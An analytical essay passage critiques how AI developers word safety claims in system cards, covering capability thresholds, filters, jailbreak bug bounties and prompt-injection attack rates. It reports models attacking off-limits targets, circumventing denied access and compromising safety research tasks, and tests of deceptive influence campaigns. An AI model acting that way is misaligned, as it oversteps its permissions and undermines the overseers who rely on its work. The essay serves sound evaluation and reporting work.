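Mowshowitz made much the same complaint in November 2026 when he asked what number would have put Mythos 5.2 above CB-2. In the model's card, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asked the same question about hacking, and admitted that he didn't know how to find the right answer.

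Anthropic could partly defend itself with an argument from Goemans and colleagues, who describe the overall level of acceptable risk in words because a number would suggest a precision that nobody can yet achieve. But they still put numbers on the individual tasks, and developers could do the same. For example, Anthropic could say that it will treat the next model as having reached CB-2 if two experts give it the top rating, or if generalists match specialists in three consecutive exercises. Such a rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would stop the company from deciding what counts as too high after it has seen the results.

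A numerical threshold makes a disagreement clearer but doesn't always settle it. Anthropic's policy has one for AI research, which applies if AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that Anthropic could not confidently say that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. By his account, Anthropic announced a day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. He believes that Mythos 5.2 had already met it.

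### Assuming the capability

Developers can reply that once a model passes the easy tests, no cheap, quick test can settle whether it has the dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes this argument about biology. The company's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported the novice trial in the hope of better evidence, but found the results ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. It calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and responds by assuming that the model may have the capability and applying the safeguards.

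Uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold was one reason Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Since 2023, the company had promised to introduce a matching set of stricter safeguards if a model crossed a threshold. It had hoped that a crossing would also help persuade governments and other companies to act, but a company can't make a strong case to others if it isn't sure that a crossing has happened. Anthropic also cited a political climate opposed to regulation, and said that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards it had envisaged for the highest levels.

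The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as targets rather than hard commitments. It also requires risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In May 2026, Anthropic also revised the threshold for new weapons to more closely match the danger it has in mind.

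Assuming that a model has a dangerous capability is a cautious policy as long as the developer can afford the safeguards. Anthropic could treat its models as having reached CB-1 because it had already built the filters. At a higher threshold, the matching safeguards may be very expensive or infeasible, which gives the company more reason to conclude that a model hasn't reached it. The evidence on whether it has is largely expert opinion. Anthropic has partly addressed this concern by giving Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than weaker models, without saying that either model reaches CB-2.

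If a developer assumes that a model is capable, its safety claim depends on whether the safeguards work, and no longer on the model's biology scores. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong safeguards are what allow it to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone. The model's filters block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security. In early testing they blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1's filters did, and Anthropic says they are just as robust. To check that statement, a reader would need to know how many dangerous requests each version lets through, because filters that block fewer requests could be either more accurate or weaker.

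Safeguards also have to cover everyone who can reach the model. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that contractors had used its models without bioweapon filters for eleven months, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the disclosure doesn't mean that any of them misused a model. But tests of the filters on the public product could not have revealed that the filters were off for contractors.

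### Google DeepMind's reasoning about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind denied that Gemini 2.5 Pro had dangerous abilities in biology and related fields, instead of assuming that it did. The company's reason was that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". This has the form of an inability argument. An attacker has to get through every stage, so a developer only needs to show that there is one stage the attacker can't manage alone and the model can't help with.

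But the words "consistently or completely" weaken the argument, because a model that helps with a bottleneck some of the time may be enough for someone who can keep trying. The published evidence was also limited. Stein-Perlman found that Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended red-teaming but gave results only for six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. He couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or would be safe even if it were stronger than one.

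Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives readers far more information for judging the claim. It includes human comparisons, a line for each automated test, the experts' rating scale and a list of the weaknesses that decided the outcome. A critic can therefore identify where the case for CB-2 is weak, as the outside review did. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now several generations old, but its report still shows that readers can do little to check a denial based on unexplained scores.

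## Wording a safety claim so that the evidence supports it

A developer can run good tests and still publish a safety claim that is broader than the tests support. Usually the claim covers more kinds of request or harm than were tested, or a different version of the product. To avoid this, the developer should write the claim after looking at the evidence and keep the words that limit its scope.

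### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Strongest statement it supports | What has to go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | On this set of prompts, the model failed on x of n, or on fewer than the previous model did | Version of the benchmark, kinds of request, runs per prompt, who or what graded the answers, instructions and filters in force, whether the test is saturated |
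| Repeated adaptive testing | Attackers with this much skill, time and access did or did not get through | Number of attempts or hours, what counted as getting through, partial successes, whether the same attackers can break a weaker system |
| Replay of real traffic | On traffic like last month's, the graders will flag about x replies in 100,000 | Dates, product, users left out, errors of earlier forecasts, the rarest failure the sample could reveal |
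| Trial with users | People like these did better, worse or not detectably differently on these tasks with the model than without it | Who took part, what the other group used, which model version, the outcome measured, the interval around the result |
| Monitoring after release | Between these dates, monitors flagged x replies in 100,000 in this product | Share of traffic covered, what the monitors tend to miss, changes to the model or filters in that period |

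The word "safe" does not appear in the middle column. A developer that combines several kinds of evidence into a verdict should also say how much harm it decided to accept.

A measured attack success rate can depend more on the kind of test than on the model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 reports tests of the model against hidden instructions from attackers. On a fixed set of 1,804 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 1.0% of the time. Anthropic also used an attacker program that its makers had trained and tested on the same 40 coding scenarios. The newest version of that program succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. An extra safeguard, which inspects incoming material for hidden instructions, cut the success rate to 12.80%, but the program still succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in 36 scenarios.

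Neither figure forecasts real attacks. A fixed list leaves out attacks devised after it was written. The trained program probably has an advantage over a real attacker, who wouldn't know the target system in advance and might get caught during 200 attempts.

Anthropic's summary calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model to date "on the external Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark", which is the fixed set. The claim is accurate only with that qualifier, because in an older version of the coding test, attacks succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5. Anthropic was right to name the benchmark, but I think the summary should also have included the adaptive results.

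A safety claim should also state the setting in which the model was tested. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14 points) without a system prompt and 94% of the time (±7 points) with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat site. A company that builds its own product on the model shouldn't quote the 94%, because that result was measured with the chat site's system prompt.

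### Astra and the planted targets

OpenAI's test of planted targets supports a comparison between two models and little else. On the hardest ExploitGym problems, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so it had many opportunities to cheat.

OpenAI warns in the card that this zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. The test used two planted services and unusually hard problems, and OpenAI ran it without the product's hacking safeguards.

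The comparison holds despite these limits because both models faced the same problems under the same conditions, and the gap is very large. A model that attacks 55.4% of the time would complete ten independent runs without attacking only about once in 3,200 sets of ten. But ten runs without an attack would also be compatible with an attack rate as high as 26%. OpenAI evidently did more than ten runs, since a success rate of 1.3% requires at least 75. Even 75 runs without an attack would be compatible with a rate of up to about 4%. So a fairly small test can show that Astra attacks such targets far less often than Sol, but not that it almost never attacks them.

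Another test in the same card shows why the zero shouldn't be generalized to other situations. OpenAI gave the models office tasks that included a warning or a denied request for access, and counted how often they looked for a way around it. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, so Astra again did better than Sol but did not repeat its zero. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI again left the product's safeguards off.

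There is also some reason to discount the size of the improvement. OpenAI built the planted-target test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it was looking for a failure it had just seen. It did not train Astra on planted targets, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. A new model may improve most on the failures its developer has in mind. I would therefore accept "Astra attacked the planted targets far less often than Sol" without much hesitation, but I would accept "Astra is better aligned than Sol" only if the other tests in the card supported it.

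### An inconclusive result on influence campaigns

Sometimes the right wording is that the question can't be answered from a test. Anthropic tests whether a model could run a deceptive influence campaign on social media. The model works in a simulated environment over several simulated weeks, and a grader scores its performance out of 32 points. Anthropic uses the helpful-only version because the fully trained models won't take part.

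Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 in the two scenarios, based on eight attempts at the hardest level of each. These scores are in the range Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation. To cross that threshold, a model has to run a campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and it must be able to win people's trust and lastingly change their beliefs without their noticing.

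Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test no longer separates models near the threshold. The test also used Claude to simulate the people being manipulated, so it provides little evidence about whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their new beliefs.

This seems right, and Anthropic put the word "inconclusive" in the card's summary, where people will see it. In the detailed section, though, the company writes that it doesn't believe the model has "conclusively surpassed" the threshold. It could as truthfully have written that it cannot rule out that the model has surpassed the threshold, which would give readers quite a different impression.

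In July, Anthropic used the same test to conclude that Opus 5 "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". Relying on low scores while distrusting high ones is reasonable in principle, since a model that can't manage a simulated campaign will probably not manage a real one. But the September card lists scores of 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5, and the second is only 2.5 points below Mythos 5.1's score in the same scenario, so "well below" looks generous. Anthropic could defend the phrase by stating the score at which the worrying range begins.

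After an inconclusive result, a developer must also decide how to treat the model. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards and building a more realistic test. It should also say whether it will treat the model as having crossed the threshold in the meantime, as it does for known biological weapons.

### "Made safe for general use"

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 as a model "we've made safe for general use". Most readers would take this to mean that anyone can use the model for ordinary purposes without a serious risk of harm to themselves or others, and under advertising law that implied meaning would count. The announcement offers this evidence:

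- Filters pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In hacking tests with the filters set to block such requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress. Nobody tried to evade the filters in those tests.
- An outside partner sent single harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them.
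- Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for finding flaws. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. Other outside testers had not found one either, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.
- In an automated audit, Mythos 5 showed about as little misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected the same of Fable 5.

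This is strong evidence that misusing Fable 5 for hacking would be hard. The evidence for biology is much weaker, because Anthropic explains why it made the biology filters broad but reports no attempt to get past them. For other harms, such as bad advice to someone in crisis, it refers readers to the system card. Anthropic also says in the announcement that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, which is hard to reconcile with the word "safe".

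Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

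The suspension doesn't prove that Fable 5 was unsafe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and that government testers agreed Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is an interested party, however, and it says the suspension order gave no details of the security concern.

The episode does show that the word "safe" did not help settle the dispute, because the original claim did not specify what kind of bypass would make it false. Anthropic thought one narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model, while the government evidently thought it might be.

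Anthropic later pointed out that the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four points:

1. how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
2. how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks
3. how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
4. how easily other people could find it

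If Anthropic had published such a scale in June and named the score it would treat as a failure, anyone could have compared the Amazon report with it.

The company was already more precise on the day of the suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) claimed that its safeguards greatly reduce the likelihood of misuse, that they work better than those of any earlier model, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. All three claims are easier to support than "safe", though the statement leaves out the UK institute's progress. Anthropic also claimed that the safeguards bring Fable 5's risks down to about those of models already on the market. A count of testing hours alone can't support this claim, because it depends on how much damage a successful attacker could do with each model.

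A narrower launch sentence might have read:

> We are releasing Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that pass most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. In more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing, nobody found a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked tasks, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. We expect people to find narrower ways around the filters, and we will monitor use so we can block those workarounds.

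The Amazon report would not have contradicted this wording, because it ends with a prediction of such reports. A customer can still learn from the wording what Anthropic decided and why.

Anthropic's wording has moved in this direction. On 30 June, it wrote that it had released Fable 5 with safeguards "to make it safer for general use". "Safer" here most obviously means safer than the same model without safeguards, and Anthropic has evidence for that. In November, Anthropic credited safeguards for the general release of Fable 5.2, giving the decision and the main reason for it without using the word "safe".

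### Regressions under a reassuring headline

A developer can also mislead by where it places information in its documentation. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a comparison that researchers at the Norwegian institute published while the models were offline. They compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

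The Simula researchers' sharpest criticism concerns results that got worse. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also handled self-harm less well and blocked fewer hidden-instruction attacks. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but inconspicuously, under a reassuring headline. The researchers call this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

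The sevenfold figure would be clearer with the two underlying rates, which Simula's summary doesn't give. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would worry people less than one from 10% to 70%. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, where the only alignment result is that Mythos 5 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.8. Both findings can be correct because they come from different tests, but a fair announcement would have included the sevenfold increase.

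The researchers also found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on in-house software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. They criticise a background safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. But they also found that Anthropic gives more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' models and about test material that leaked into training.

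### What reporting standards ask for

Checklists can help with omissions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew one up for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They based its questions on what an outsider would need to know to judge a result:

- What danger does the test bear on, and which score would rule it in or out? What does a typical question look like?
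- How many questions are there, and who or what grades the answers?
- Which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, and how did the testers bring out its full ability?
- What was the score, how uncertain is it, and how many times did they run the test?
- How did people do on the same test? If nobody measured that, what is the alternative comparison?
- What does the developer conclude, what result would have changed its mind, and who disagreed?

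A developer can satisfy every item in STREAM and still have a poor test, because the items cover only how the test is reported. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body and publishing that body's statement.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against 23 criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen criteria were met at least partly by at least one report for some test, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven. None printed an example question, described in full how the testers had elicited the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion.

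The reports met fewer criteria for any single test than the combined total suggests. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one laboratory benchmark but only 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The scores involve some judgement, and all three scorers had helped to write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies and considered the objections. The companies wrote these reports before the standard existed, so the low scores don't mean that anyone ignored it.

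Two of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using an easy format with one right answer per question. In the harder format that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easy format had hidden.

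Other proposals deal with the circumstances of a test. McCaslin and colleagues describe "audit cards", which record details such as the computing power and data the evaluators had, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. These details would help a reader of the Astra card, for example, judge how strongly a three-day outside test supports a safety claim. NIST, the US standards agency, issued draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and asked for comments. A developer that cites it should name the version, since drafts change.

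### How much qualification a reader can use

One could object that this makes cards worse by making them longer. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, and Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents in detail, admits that he had to skip parts. A hospital's purchasing manager is even more likely to do so, so a warning on page 240 protects the developer more than the reader.

Careful disclosure can also attract more criticism than silence. Reed and colleagues picked three of the most detailed reports available, because some other companies had published too little to score. A company that reports a regression gives its critics something to publicize, and its lawyers may well suggest leaving the next one out. Critics could reduce this incentive to withhold results by naming the companies that published nothing and scoring them at zero.

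I think the objection is right about length but not about the verdict itself. The narrower sentence for Fable 5 is one short paragraph. Most STREAM items are facts that fit in a table, and McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template for them. The hard part is deciding which qualifications belong next to the verdict. A useful test is whether a reader would act differently without them. A bank's security team would want to know that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, but the name of the grading model can go in an appendix.

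A developer should still give a verdict, because it has usually seen more evidence than anyone outside. A list of scores without a conclusion leaves the judgement to the people least able to make it. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes" but thinks most of them are good. A plain verdict is fine if the developer also gives its main reasons and the result that would change its mind, which amounts to a very short safety case.

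### The invented entry, rewritten

The original entry read: "The model refused all 1,000 harmful test prompts and is safe for general use." Suppose the developer has kept good records and has also replayed some of its old conversations. With invented details, it could write:

> We are releasing this model as a chat assistant for adults, without tools. In May 2026 it refused all 1,000 prompts in version 2 of our harmful-request set, sent once each as single messages with the product's filters off. People read every answer. Because the prompts are variants of only 50 templates about malware, fraud, weapons and self-harm, the model could still fail on up to about 6% of new requests of these kinds. It also refused 40 of 1,000 harmless prompts with similar wording. We then replayed 200,000 messages that adults sent to our current model in April. Our graders flagged 9 of the new model's replies,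 compared with 31 of the current model's. These counts do not measure whether anyone came to harm, and the sample is too small to reveal very rare failures. We judge the risk acceptable because the new model replaces one that fails more often. We will publish the rate in actual use after 60 days, and go back to the old model if the new one is worse.

The reason given for the verdict is modest, and a reader who thinks the current model is already too dangerous can reject it. A developer that has only the 1,000 refusals could write only the first paragraph. It could still release the model, but it couldn't cite the test as proof that the release was safe.
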